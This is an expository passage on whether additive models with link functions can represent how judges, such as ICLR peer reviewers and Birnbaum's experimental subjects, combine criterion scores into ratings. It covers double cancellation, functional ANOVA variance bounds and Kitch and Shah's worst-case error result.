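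Reviewers differ in how they turn criterion scores into ratings. In the 2026 data, their ratings differed from those the pooled function gives for the same criterion scores by a median of about 0.8 points. Some of that gap is rounding, because the form allows only even numbers while the pooled function can take any value in between. One per cent of the reviews were off by more than three points, which is too much for rounding to explain, though those reviewers may have had good reasons that none of the three criteria covers.

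Studying a single judge who rates thousands of items avoids the problem of pooling. No human reviewer rates that many, but a language model can. Kitch and Shah had a set of reviews by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, of the same ICLR 2024 papers that the human reviewers had rated. GPT-4o's curves bent where the human ones were straight. They flattened at the top when the other criteria were rated 2, and steepened when those criteria were rated 3. Averaging could have straightened the human curves, or GPT-4o may judge papers differently from people. These data cannot separate the two explanations.

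## When does rescaling the scores remove an interaction?

In the ICLR 2026 reviews, an extra point on one criterion raised the rating about three times as much for strong papers as for weak ones. Reviewers may really judge that way, or they may add up the merits of every paper in the same way but bunch their low ratings together when they fill in the form. In the second case, the interaction comes from the response scale, and applying a suitable increasing function to the ratings would remove it, though only some interactions can be removed this way.

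### Interactions that a link can absorb

The simplest case is the product reviewer, who multiplies soundness by contribution and halves the result. The table repeats this reviewer's six ratings and gives the base-2 logarithm of each. The headings list soundness first, then contribution.

| | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
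| Logarithm of the rating | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 2 | 2.58 | 3 |

On the logarithmic scale, the gains from better soundness are 0.58 and 0.42 at both levels of contribution, so the interaction is gone. The same thing happens with every Cobb-Douglas rule, provided the scores are positive:

$$\log\big(x_1^{a_1}x_2^{a_2}\big) = a_1\log x_1 + a_2\log x_2.$$

Physicists conventionally write their laws as products, but Luce and Narens (1983) point out that a sum of logarithms would represent the same order equally well. So we can't tell from a judge's rankings alone whether the judge multiplies or adds.

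The interaction in the rule "accept if both criteria are met" isn't removable in the strict sense, because rescaling the decisions can't make it disappear. There are only two possible decisions, so any increasing function gives one value to the three rejected combinations of passes and fails and a higher value to the accepted one. Passing the second criterion still helps only items that pass the first. A GAM can represent the rule exactly by counting the passes and applying a link that jumps from 0 to 1 when the count reaches 2. But this link gives totals of 0 and 1 the same decision, so no function of the decision can separate them again.

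A GAM can even represent the weakest-criterion rule, under which the rating depends only on the lower of the two scores. Give scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 the values 0, 100, 110 and 111 on both curves, then add:

| Lower of the two scores | Possible totals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 111 |
| 2 | 200 to 211 |
| 3 | 220 to 221 |
| 4 | 222 |

The ranges don't overlap, so a link with four flat stretches can give each range its own rating. This works because each step up the curve adds much less than the one before, and a very low score on one criterion lowers the sum by more than the other criterion can raise it. Linear regression failed to learn the minimum rule in Kitch and Shah's simulations, but that is no evidence that a GAM with a learned link would also fail.

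This depends on the analyst being free to choose the link. An analyst who fixes the link in advance, or uses none, will find an interaction in all three judges' ratings.

### A table that no link can repair

If the link can be any non-decreasing function, only the order of the judgements can be evidence against a GAM. Around 1960, researchers began to work out which orders a sum can produce. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* credits the resulting theory, additive conjoint measurement, to Debreu (1960) and to Luce and Tukey (1964). In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer describe the theory's central question as whether a monotonic rescaling of the scores can remove the interaction.

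For two criteria, the key condition is *double cancellation*. Take three levels of each criterion, and write $f(i, j)$ for the score of an item at level $i$ on the first and level $j$ on the second. Double cancellation requires that

$$\text{if } f(1,2) < f(2,1) \text{ and } f(2,3) < f(3,2), \text{ then } f(1,3) \le f(3,1).$$

To prove that every GAM satisfies this, let $r_i$ and $c_j$ be the values of the two curves. The link never decreases, so a lower score can only come from a lower total:

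$$r_1 + c_2 < r_2 + c_1,$$
$$r_2 + c_3 < r_3 + c_2.$$

Adding these and cancelling $r_2$ and $c_2$, the two terms that give the condition its name, leaves

$$r_1 + c_3 < r_3 + c_1,$$

so $f(1,3)$ cannot be higher than $f(3,1)$.

Kitch and Shah give a table that breaks the condition. Suppose it belongs to a reviewer who scores soundness and contribution from 1 to 3 and gives an overall rating between 0 and 1:

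| | Contribution 1 | Contribution 2 | Contribution 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Soundness 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Soundness 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

This reviewer never lowers a rating when a criterion score rises. She prefers a decent paper with a trivial idea (rated 0.3) to a flawed paper with a decent idea (0.2). She also prefers a flawless paper with a decent idea (0.8) to a decent paper with a brilliant idea (0.7). But she prefers a flawed paper with a brilliant idea (0.6) to a flawless paper with a trivial idea (0.4). None of these preferences seems odd.

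In a GAM, the first preference means that going from 1 to 2 is worth more on soundness than on contribution. The second means the same for going from 2 to 3. Going all the way from 1 to 3 must then also be worth more on soundness, but the third preference requires the opposite:

$$r_3 + c_1 < r_1 + c_3.$$

Adding this to the first two inequalities gives $r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + c_1 + c_2 + c_3$ on both sides, so this total would have to be smaller than itself. Changing the shapes of the curves doesn't remove this contradiction, because it holds whatever the sizes of the steps. Changing the link doesn't remove it either, because a link cannot reverse the order of two totals.

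The trouble comes from how much a brilliant idea does for a flawed paper. Raising contribution from 2 to 3 lifts the rating by 0.4 when soundness is 1, but by only 0.1 when soundness is 3. A difference of that kind doesn't always rule out a GAM. It does here because it is big enough to reverse one of the comparisons. (Kitch and Shah use this table as the building block for a result about rankings.)

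One might hope to fix the problem by adding a product of the two curves, as the product-interaction model does. Kitch and Shah prove that this model fails too, using a table with four levels per criterion. For our reviewer, whose rating rises with every extra point, three levels are already enough. Leaving out the constant, the total in the product-interaction model can be rewritten as

$$\gamma_1h_1 + \gamma_2h_2 + \gamma_{12}h_1h_2 = \frac{(\gamma_2 + \gamma_{12}h_1)(\gamma_1 + \gamma_{12}h_2)}{\gamma_{12}} - \frac{\gamma_1\gamma_2}{\gamma_{12}}.$$

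Raising $h_1$ by one unit changes the total by $\gamma_1 + \gamma_{12}h_2$, and raising $h_2$ by one unit changes it by $\gamma_2 + \gamma_{12}h_1$. Since the rating always rises with either criterion, the first expression must be positive at every level of contribution and the second at every level of soundness. The total is a constant plus a multiple of the product of these two expressions, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. (If $\gamma_{12}$ is negative, the same argument works with the signs of the logarithms reversed.) The model is therefore a GAM with a different link, so it can't reproduce the table. With two criteria and a free link, the product term adds nothing for a judge like this one. It does help if the link is fixed or there are more criteria.

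Double cancellation is necessary but not sufficient for a GAM to fit, as Perline and colleagues note. The proof extends to longer lists of comparisons in which each level appears equally often on both sides, so a table that comes from a GAM must pass all of those too.

### Three or more criteria

With more than two criteria, the reviewer's rankings must also satisfy *preferential independence*, which means that when two items have the same scores on some criteria, their ranking doesn't depend on what those shared scores are. With only two criteria, this condition is weak. Two papers with the same contribution can differ only in soundness, so the sounder paper must rank higher at every level of contribution. The reviewer in the table above meets this condition but still violates double cancellation.

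With three criteria, two items can share one score and differ on the other two, in opposite directions. Here are the ratings of an invented hotel guest:

| | Rooms 5, location 3 | Rooms 3, location 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cleanliness 4 | 5 | 4 |

This guest cares most about location when the hotels are dirty, because she stays out all day, and most about the room when they are clean, because she spends her evenings there. Her ranking of the two hotels therefore depends on how clean they both are, which violates preferential independence. No GAM can fit both rows, because equal cleanliness adds the same amount to both hotels' totals and so can't change which total is higher.

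An analyst who checks double cancellation for two criteria at a time can miss an interaction that no rescaling removes. The first section described a peer reviewer whose rating is $(3x_1 + x_2x_3)/4$, where $x_1$ is soundness, $x_2$ contribution and $x_3$ presentation. If we hold either presentation or contribution fixed, the rating is a weighted sum of the other two criteria, plus a constant if any. If we hold soundness fixed, the rating is a constant plus a multiple of $x_2x_3$, which becomes additive when we subtract the constant and take logarithms. Every two-way table therefore passes double cancellation. But no single GAM fits all the tables together, because the trade-off between soundness and contribution changes with presentation.

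### Is a removable interaction real?

When an increasing function can remove an interaction, the order of the scores doesn't show whether the interaction came from the judgement or from the response scale. In their 1971 book *Foundations of Measurement*, Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky held that such an interaction should be attributed to the scale. Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, thought this too extreme because it assumes that the additive model is right. He ran four experiments to test that assumption.

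Birnbaum asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to judge how much they would like a person described by two adjectives. He separated this judgement into two steps. The student first combines the adjectives into an impression, then turns the impression into a response. The second step is the link.

In the first experiment, 300 students rated people described by pairs of adjectives, on a scale from 1 ("dislike very very much") to 9 ("like very very much"). Each student saw all 25 pairings of two sets of five adjectives, both ranging from very unlikeable to very likeable. The second adjective had little effect on the rating when the first was bad, and a larger effect when the first was likeable. If the students had added or averaged the two values, replacing "malicious" with "loyal" would have raised the rating by the same amount whatever the other adjective was. Nearly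 nine out of ten students showed this pattern of unequal effects individually, so it did not come from averaging over people who judge in different ways.

However, a computer program that searched for the best increasing transformation of the mean ratings removed most of the interaction. The students might therefore have added up the adjectives and then used the nine-point scale unevenly. These ratings alone could not show whether they had.

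Birnbaum next changed the way students responded. Some rated how much they would dislike the person, some used 20 categories, and some made a mark on a line. Others used no numbers and chose, from a list of 22 adjective pairs, the one closest in likeableness to the pair they were judging. The interaction appeared every time, so a quirk of the nine-point scale is unlikely to explain it, though all the methods could in principle be uneven in the same way.

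In the third experiment, 90 students did two tasks using nine-point scales. They rated how much they would like a person described by two adjectives, and they rated the difference in likeableness between two people described by one adjective each. The difference ratings fitted a simple subtraction of one adjective's value from the other's, with only a small departure in one of the three sets of adjectives. The combined ratings showed the usual interaction. A transformation that made the combined ratings additive would have stopped the difference ratings from fitting subtraction. The additive model must therefore be wrong, unless students turn impressions into ratings differently in the two tasks.

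The fourth experiment avoids that assumption. Another 195 students compared two people with two adjectives each and rated the difference in likeableness. Consider someone who is loyal and understanding and someone who is malicious and understanding. If $u$ and $v$ are the values of the first and second adjectives and impressions are additive, the difference between the two people is

$$\big[u(\text{loyal}) + v(\text{understanding})\big] - \big[u(\text{malicious}) + v(\text{understanding})\big] = u(\text{loyal}) - u(\text{malicious}).$$

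The shared adjective cancels out, so the difference should be just as large if both people are obnoxious instead of understanding. Students should give equal differences equal ratings, even if they use the scale unevenly. Birnbaum had to assume only that they give a larger felt difference a higher rating.

The students' mean ratings were far from equal. A rating of 5 meant the student liked both people equally, and higher ratings meant a stronger preference for the person with the better adjective.

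| Adjectives compared | Rating when both people share a bad adjective | Rating when both people share a good adjective |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere against phony | 6.31 (mean) | 7.42 (trustworthy) |
| Honest against deceitful | 6.26 (cruel) | 7.89 (dependable) |
| Loyal against malicious | 6.37 (obnoxious) | 7.58 (understanding) |

Each of the 195 students made four such comparisons. For 170 students, more comparisons went in the direction of the earlier interaction than against it, and for only 12 did more go against it. When asked directly about differences, students thus reported that honesty makes a bigger difference to how much they like a dependable person than to how much they like a cruel one. This is good evidence that the interaction is part of the judgement. It assumes that students compared overall impressions, as instructed, and not just the adjectives that differed. But students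 who ignored the shared adjective should have given equal ratings, which would have hidden the interaction rather than created it.

### Anderson's case for trusting ratings

Norman Anderson, whose list of adjectives Birnbaum used, had argued for years that people form impressions by averaging, and that their ratings measure those impressions faithfully. Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, sets out his reasoning. Suppose that people add or average, that their ratings are linear in their impressions, and that one stimulus doesn't change the value of another. The ratings, plotted with one curve for each level of the second stimulus, will then form parallel curves. If any of these assumptions fails, the curves will generally not be parallel. Parallel curves therefore support all three assumptions, though two failures could cancel each other out.

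Anderson's best evidence that ratings are linear comes from judgements of grey. In an experiment by David Weiss, people judged the average greyness of two chips, either by rating it or by magnitude estimation, in which they choose numbers in proportion to what they see. The ratings gave parallel curves and the magnitude estimates did not. The two methods are not linearly related, so at most one can be linear, and the parallel curves favour ratings. Anderson also compared three tasks: rating the average greyness of two chips, rating the difference between them, and picking a chip halfway between them. All three gave virtually the same scale of greyness. The last task involves no ratings, so the agreement would be surprising if ratings seriously distorted what people saw.

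This is a strong case for greyness, but parallel curves don't always mean additive judgement. Birnbaum points out that people use a rating scale differently depending on which other items they see. An experimenter could therefore adjust the items until the curves were parallel, which would amount to rescaling the ratings. An uneven scale can apparently hide an interaction as well as create one. In a possible example from Birnbaum's own data, the ratings were nearly parallel for neutral and likeable adjectives, but when he worked out the impressions from the difference judgements instead, the curves still diverged in two of the three sets.

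Birnbaum and Anderson disagreed less about rescaling. Anderson had proposed rescaling responses in 1962, and he did so when he had other evidence that the response scale was uneven. But he warned that increasing transformations are so flexible that they can remove real departures from a model, so a good fit afterwards may mean little. Some interactions can't be removed this way. When six people chose a rod that looked halfway in length between two others, no increasing transformation could make their choices additive. The departure from additivity that remained after the best transformation was only 0.07% of the systematic variance, but it was statistically reliable.

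Anderson could also explain interactions like Birnbaum's without giving up averaging. If an adjective's weight depends on how likeable it is, a bad trait can count for more than a good one, and he agreed that it would then be wrong to transform the ratings until they are additive. Birnbaum preferred a simpler version, in which the weight depends only on which adjective is the worse of the two:

$$\text{impression} = \big(\tfrac12 + w\big)\times\text{lower value} + \big(\tfrac12 - w\big)\times\text{higher value}.$$

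With $w = 0$ this is a plain average, and with $w = \tfrac12$ it is the weakest-criterion rule. With $w = \tfrac14$, values of 2 and 8 give an impression of 3.5 instead of 5. Birnbaum's data could not distinguish his version from Anderson's, but in both a bad trait limits how much a good one can help.

### What this means for a fitted model

A GAM with a learned link would fit the mean ratings from Birnbaum's first experiment well, whether the curvature comes from the impression or from the scale. The link could be the transformation that removed most of the interaction in that experiment. A GAM can therefore predict the ratings well even though Birnbaum showed that impressions aren't additive.

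It would still miss a few of the details. Students liked a self-confident person better than a shy one in most combinations, but they liked a self-confident, malicious person less than a shy, malicious one. Birnbaum suspected that an active trait amplifies the trait it accompanies, and tested the idea with 130 more students. They preferred an aggressive, honest person to a hesitant, honest one, but a hesitant, rude person to an aggressive, rude one. No link can repair this reversal, because aggressiveness would have to be worth both more and less than hesitancy. (An isotonic function can't represent it either.)

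The source of a removable interaction matters more when someone averages the ratings. Kitch and Shah use a simplified model of ICLR that accepts the papers with the highest mean ratings. Suppose one paper receives a 2 and an 8, and another a 4 and a 5. The first has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. If we take base-2 logarithms of the ratings, which makes a multiplicative reviewer additive, the second has the higher mean, 2.16 against 2. Each reviewer ranks the papers the same way on both scales, but a conference choosing between these two would accept a different one depending on the scale.

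ICLR's reviewers only rate papers, so we can't tell from their reviews which scale reflects their judgements. A study could adapt Birnbaum's fourth experiment and ask reviewers to compare improvements, for example by judging whether better presentation makes more difference to a sound paper or to an unsound one.

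## How far off can the best additive model be?

Some interactions in a judge's ratings barely affect how well an additive model fits, while others leave even the best additive model hardly better than guessing the average rating every time. For additive models without a link function, we can calculate the loss of fit exactly if the criteria vary independently of one another.

### Splitting the variance

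Take a judge with two criteria, and let $\bar f$ be the average overall score. The main effect of the first criterion is the average score of items at each of its levels, measured from $\bar f$:

$$f_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_1] - \bar f.$$

If papers with soundness 3 get a 6 on average and all papers together average 5, then $f_1(3) = 1$. The second criterion has a main effect $f_2$ of the same kind, and whatever is left over is the interaction term:

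$$f(x) = \bar f + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2).$$

This is Hoeffding's decomposition, from 1948, which statisticians also call the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) gives it for any number of independent criteria. Each group of criteria has its own term, built from averages like the one above. The decomposition also supplies the convention that models with surfaces need for dividing a function between the curves and the surfaces. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) uses it for this purpose.

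The first three terms form an additive model, and no additive model does better. To see why, average the interaction term over all items with the same $x_1$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{12} \mid x_1] = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] - \bar f - f_1(x_1) - \mathbb{E}[f_2(x_2) \mid x_1] = 0.$$

The first three terms on the right cancel by the definition of $f_1$. The last is zero because $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and $f_2$ averages to zero. So the interaction term is uncorrelated with every function of $x_1$ and, by the same argument, with every function of $x_2$. For any additive model $g$, the mean squared gap therefore splits in two:

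$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[f_{12}^2] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f + f_1 + f_2 - g)^2\big].$$

The analyst can make the second part zero by choosing $g = \bar f + f_1 + f_2$, but no choice of $g$ affects the first part. The approximation error of the additive class is therefore the variance of the interaction term. The variances also add up,

$$\text{Var}(f) = \text{Var}(f_1) + \text{Var}(f_2) + \text{Var}(f_{12}),$$

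so the share of variance that the best additive model explains is the share due to the main effects.

With more criteria, the approximation error is the sum of the variances of the interaction terms for all pairs, triples and larger groups. If the model includes an unrestricted function of every pair of criteria, only the variances of terms for three or more criteria count towards the error. *Approximating #BIS in $\exp(\widetilde O(n^{1/3}))$ Time* (2026), which applies the decomposition to a counting problem in computer science, states this rule for interactions of any order.

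### A judge who wants both criteria met

The simplest interaction comes from a judge who accepts an item only if it meets both of two yes-or-no criteria. If acceptance scores 1, rejection scores 0, and all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 1/4. Items that meet the first criterion are accepted half the time and the others never, so its main effect is +1/4 when it is met and −1/4 when it isn't. The second criterion has the same main effect.

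| Criteria met | Judge | Best additive model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 |
| First only | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Second only | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Neither | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

The best additive model misses every case by 1/4, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The judge's scores have a variance of 3/16, of which the two main effects contribute 1/16 each. The model therefore explains 2/3 of the variance. (The reviewer in the first section who gives an 8 to papers with two high scores and a 2 to the rest follows this rule on a scale six points long, which is why the model missed by 1.5 points.)

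The share depends on how often items meet the criteria. If each is met with probability $p$, it is

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

For the same judging rule, the additive model explains 95% of the variance at $p = 0.9$ but only 18% at $p = 0.1$. When most items pass, nearly all rejected items fail just one criterion, so a sum of penalties describes them well.

The calculation also relies on independence, and real criteria are often correlated. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, point out that when criteria are dependent, some of the terms are correlated, so their variances no longer sum to the total variance. Adding up the averages also no longer gives the best additive model. If 40% of items meet both criteria, 40% meet neither, and 10% meet each one alone, adding up the averages predicts 1.2 for items that meet both. The best additive model predicts 0.9 for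 those items, 0.4 for items that meet only one criterion, and −0.1 for items that meet neither.

This model has a mean squared error of 0.04 and explains 83% of the variance, both better than when the criteria are independent. But its predictions are off by only 0.1 for the common cases and by 0.4 for the mixed ones. The judge's rule matters most for the mixed items, because they are strong in one respect and fail in another, but an average over all items gives them little weight. If instead 40% of items meet each criterion alone and only 10% meet both, the mean squared error is again 0.04, but the share of variance explained falls to 56% because the judge's scores vary less.

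### Some judges are nearly additive and some are not at all

The same method gives exact answers for several other rules. In the table, each yes-or-no criterion is met half the time, the other scores are spread evenly over the range given, and the criteria are independent. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, on the scale of the judge's own scores.

| Judge's rule | Variance of the scores | Variance of the main effects | Share explained | Typical error |
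|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two scores from 1 to 2 | 55/144 | 54/144 | 98% | 0.08 |
| Product of two scores from 0 to 1 | 7/144 | 6/144 | 86% | 0.08 |
| Lower of two scores from 0 to 1 | 5/90 | 4/90 | 80% | 0.11 |
| Both of two yes-or-no criteria met | 3/16 | 2/16 | 67% | 0.25 |
| All of three met | 7/64 | 3/64 | 43% | 0.25 |
| All of five met | 31/1,024 | 5/1,024 | 16% | 0.16 |
| Exactly one of two met | 1/4 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

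For the products, write each score as its mean $\mu$ plus a deviation, $u$ or $v$:

$$x_1x_2 = (\mu + u)(\mu + v) = \mu^2 + \mu u + \mu v + uv.$$

The terms $\mu u$ and $\mu v$ are the main effects and $uv$ is the interaction. If the deviations have variance $\sigma^2$, the share explained is $2\mu^2/(2\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$. Both ranges are one unit long, so $\sigma^2$ is 1/12 and the interaction has the same size in each. What differs is $\mu$, which is 1.5 in one case and 0.5 in the other. The main effects are three times as large when the scores run from 1 to 2, and they swamp the interaction. (A later section gives a general bound for narrow ranges of scores.)

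When the judge uses the lower of two scores, the average rating of items with a first score of $x_1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(x_1, x_2) \mid x_1] = \int_0^{x_1} t\,dt + x_1(1 - x_1) = x_1 - \tfrac12x_1^2.$$

This curve has a variance of 1/45, so the two main effects together have a variance of 4/90, compared with 5/90 for the ratings. The slope of the curve is $1 - x_1$, the probability that the other score is higher and the first criterion therefore limits the rating. An additive model fitted to this judge thus shows diminishing returns on both criteria, although the judge's rule contains no such curve. The model is furthest off at the ends of the scale, where it predicts −1/3 for items that score 0 on both criteria and 2/3 for items that score 1 on both.

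A fifth of the variance may sound like a small loss, but it soon dominates once there are enough data. In Kitch and Shah's simulations of judges who follow a weighted version of this rule, linear regression had about 1.2 times the error of their flexible procedure with 50 samples. With 1,000 samples it had more than 13 times the error. (Linear regression can't bend its curves, so part of that gap would disappear with an additive model.)

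For a judge who requires all of $n$ yes-or-no criteria, each main effect is $+2^{-n}$ or $-2^{-n}$, and the judge accepts an item with probability $2^{-n}$. The share explained is therefore

$$\frac{n \cdot 4^{-n}}{2^{-n}(1 - 2^{-n})} = \frac{n}{2^n - 1}.$$

With ten criteria, the best additive model explains only 1% of the variance in the judge's decisions. That figure makes the model look worse than it is, because this judge accepts only one item in 1,024, so even a model that always predicts rejection is almost always right. If rejection is scored 0 and acceptance 1, the best additive model has a root-mean-square error of 0.03.

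An additive model can do no better than a constant when a judge wants exactly one of two criteria met, like a diner who wants one spicy course but not two. Items that meet the first criterion are accepted half the time, and so are items that don't. The same is true of the second criterion, so the main effects are zero and the best additive model predicts 1/2 for every item. With more criteria, adding interactions may not help either. Hegland and Pestov note in *Additive models in high dimensions* that for some functions of $n$ variables, a constant is the best fit even among models with every interaction of up to $n-1$ variables. One example is a judge who accepts an item when it meets an odd number of the $n$ criteria.

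However, these last judges are not isotonic, since meeting one more criterion can turn an acceptance into a rejection. An isotonic judge, who never penalises better scores, can have main effects that are all zero only by giving every item the same score. Suppose we compare items with soundness 1 and items with soundness 4. Under independence, each combination of scores on the other criteria is equally common in both groups, and for each combination the sounder item scores at least as high. The two averages can therefore be equal only if changing soundness from 1 to 4 never changes the judge's score. The same argument applies to the other criteria.

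### Groups of criteria

Even for an isotonic judge, the best additive model can come arbitrarily close to failing completely. The standard example is a judge who accepts an item if it meets every criterion in at least one group. A doctor, for instance, might refer a patient to a specialist if the patient has every symptom in any one of several sets. Computer scientists call this rule the tribes function.

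With $s$ groups of $w$ criteria each, one criterion makes a difference only if the item meets the other $w-1$ criteria in its group and completes none of the other groups. The probability of this is

$$I = 2^{-(w-1)}\big(1 - 2^{-w}\big)^{s-1},$$

a formula that *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions* (2024) gives along with one for the variance. For an isotonic judge, this probability is also the average rise in the score when the item meets the criterion, a fact that Bun (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem and Majority*, proves in an equivalent form. Each main effect is therefore $+I/2$ or $-I/2$. If the judge accepts a fraction $P$ of all items, the additive model explains a share of

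$$\frac{sw\,I^2/4}{P(1-P)}.$$

The last column of the table below adds the variance of all the pairwise terms, which we can calculate from the coefficients in *Approximate resilience, monotonicity, and the complexity of agnostic learning* (2014).

| Groups | Criteria in all | Items accepted | Chance that a given criterion matters | Share explained by the additive model | Share explained with a surface for every pair |
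|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 2 | 4 | 44% | 38% | 57% | 92% |
| 5 groups of 3 | 15 | 49% | 15% | 32% | 68% |
| 22 groups of 5 | 110 | 50% | 3% | 11% | 35% |

The judge accepts about half of the items in each row, so rare acceptance doesn't explain the low shares here, though it did for the judge who requires ten criteria. In the last row, always predicting 1/2 gives a typical error of 0.50, and the best additive model gives 0.47. The share explained is even lower with larger groups, at 0.7% for 710 groups of ten. Surfaces also fail, but only with more criteria. *Approximate resilience* proves that for any fixed order of interaction, the share explained by all terms up to that order goes to zero as the number of criteria grows.

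The best additive model can't do much worse than this for any isotonic judge who accepts half of all items and rejects the rest. *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) proves that the main effects of such a judge keep a share of at least order $(\log n)^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of criteria. The tribes function shows that this bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

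The tribes function shows that an additive model can fit an isotonic judge badly, but it seems a poor guide to how large the error usually is for real judges. Few forms have 110 criteria, and with four the additive model still explains more than half of the variance. The example also assumes that the criteria within a group are independent, which symptoms of one illness are not. At the other extreme, if the five symptoms in each of the 22 groups always occur together, in one patient out of 32, the additive model explains 70% of the variance instead of 11%, because each group acts like a single criterion.

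### What a link and products can repair

All these figures are for additive models without a link function. A link removes the interaction from a product of positive scores and lets a GAM reproduce the rule "accept if both criteria are met" exactly (see the previous section), so the typical errors of 0.08 and 0.25 in the table fall to zero.

A link helps less with groups of criteria. With two groups of two, the judge accepts an item that meets only criteria 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, but rejects one that meets only 1 and 3, or only 2 and 4. In a GAM, the totals of the two accepted items have the same sum as those of the two rejected items, because each criterion is counted once in each sum. The accepted totals therefore can't both be higher than both rejected totals, so no GAM fits this judge exactly. A GAM can still get fairly close. One way is to weight criteria 1 and 2 at 4 each and criteria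 3 and 4 at 3 each, with a link that turns totals below 6 into 0, totals from 6 to 7 into 0.2 and higher totals into 1. This GAM explains 80% of the variance, against 57% for the additive model.

The benefit of the link disappears as the groups become larger and more numerous. Peres's theorem (O'Donnell, 2014, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*) implies that when a cut-off is applied to a weighted sum, most of the variance in the result comes from low-order interactions, however many criteria there are. Almost none of the tribes function's variance comes from them, so it can hardly be correlated with any such cut-off rule. In the limit, even a GAM with a freely chosen link predicts this judge no better than a constant does. The product-interaction model, by contrast, fits the judge perfectly, because with yes-or-no criteria its $2^n$ coefficients can reproduce any rule.

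For graded criteria, an additive model with a link and free curves can't approximate every continuous function. In *Nomographic functions are nowhere dense*, Buck (1982) proves that functions of the form $F(h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_n(x_n))$ are nowhere dense among the continuous functions, where $F$ and the curves can be any continuous functions, so the link $F$ doesn't have to be increasing. In other words, arbitrarily close to any continuous function there is another that all functions of this form miss by at least some fixed margin. Sums of several such functions are much more flexible, since $2n+1$ of them are enough to represent any continuous function of $n$ variables. Buck's theorem doesn't give the size of the margin, and it doesn't cover models that contain products.

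### An error that never shrinks

Kitch and Shah's Proposition 4.1 also covers the product-interaction model, with any non-decreasing link. It assumes that all combinations of criterion scores are equally common and that overall scores run from 0 to 1. Under these assumptions, there is a constant $C > 0$ such that, for any number of criteria $d \ge 2$ and any number of levels $m \ge 4$, even the best product-interaction model has a mean squared error of at least $C$ for some isotonic judge. A finer scale or more criteria therefore can't bring the worst-case error below $C$, and neither can more data, because this is approximation error.

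The proof starts from one table of ratings, given here in twelfths. As before, let the rows be soundness and the columns contribution.

| | Contribution 1 | Contribution 2 | Contribution 3 | Contribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Soundness 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Soundness 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Soundness 4 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

In a product-interaction model, a better contribution can only stretch or shrink the whole soundness curve. Let the slope $s_j$ be the stretching factor at contribution level $j$, and call the three steps of the curve $u_1$ (from soundness 1 to 2), $u_2$ and $u_3$.

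Now look at the ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5. The four totals must be in the same order as the ratings, so the gap between the outer two must exceed the gap between the inner two. The outer two (2 and 5) both have contribution 2 and differ by the first step in soundness. The inner two (3 and 4) both have contribution 1 and differ by the second step. Hence $s_2u_1 > s_1u_2$. Three more sets of four ratings work the same way:

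| Ratings | What they require |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | $s_2u_1 > s_1u_2$ |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | $s_2u_2 > s_3u_1$ |
| 4, 5, 8, 9 | $s_1u_3 > s_2u_2$ |
| 7, 8, 10, 11 | $s_3u_2 > s_2u_3$ |

All these slopes and steps are positive, because the ratings rise wherever they are used. The first two requirements then give

$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} < \frac{u_1}{u_2} < \frac{s_2}{s_3},$$

and the last two give

$$\frac{s_2}{s_1} < \frac{u_3}{u_2} < \frac{s_3}{s_2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{s_1}{s_2} > \frac{s_2}{s_3}.$$

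Both can't be true. The lower half of the soundness scale needs one pattern of stretching and the upper half needs the opposite, but the model has only one set of slopes for both. (Since the top-left nine ratings rise with every extra point, they already break double cancellation, which the previous section showed to be enough.)

Any product-interaction model must therefore tie or reverse at least one pair of ratings that the judge ranks differently. These two ratings are at least 1/12 apart, and tying them with the least squared error means missing each by at least 1/24. The total squared error over the 16 ratings is then at least $2 \times (1/24)^2 = 1/288$, or 1/4,608 per rating on average.

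To extend the example to finer scales, Kitch and Shah divide each criterion's scale into four equal blocks and treat all levels in a block as the same. The large table then consists of many copies of the small one, each with the same unavoidable error, so the average error stays the same. If the number of levels isn't divisible by four, the copies may fill only part of the table, though always more than a quarter, and the guaranteed error falls to 1/18,432. To add more criteria, they have the judge ignore the extra ones. With the scores on those fixed, a product-interaction model reduces to one in soundness and contribution alone, so the same contradiction applies.

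### How large is the error, really?

Kitch and Shah describe the result as an error "as bad as randomly guessing outputs up to a constant factor". This is correct in the sense usual in statistical theory. No model with predictions between 0 and 1 can have a mean squared error above 1, so an error that stays above a fixed constant is of the same order as the worst possible one. In practice, the proposition means that for some perfectly reasonable judges, an analyst can never repair a poor fit with a finer rating scale, a learned link or all $2^d$ product terms. It is a worst-case result meant to show that the error persists, and Kitch and Shah didn't try to make the constant large.

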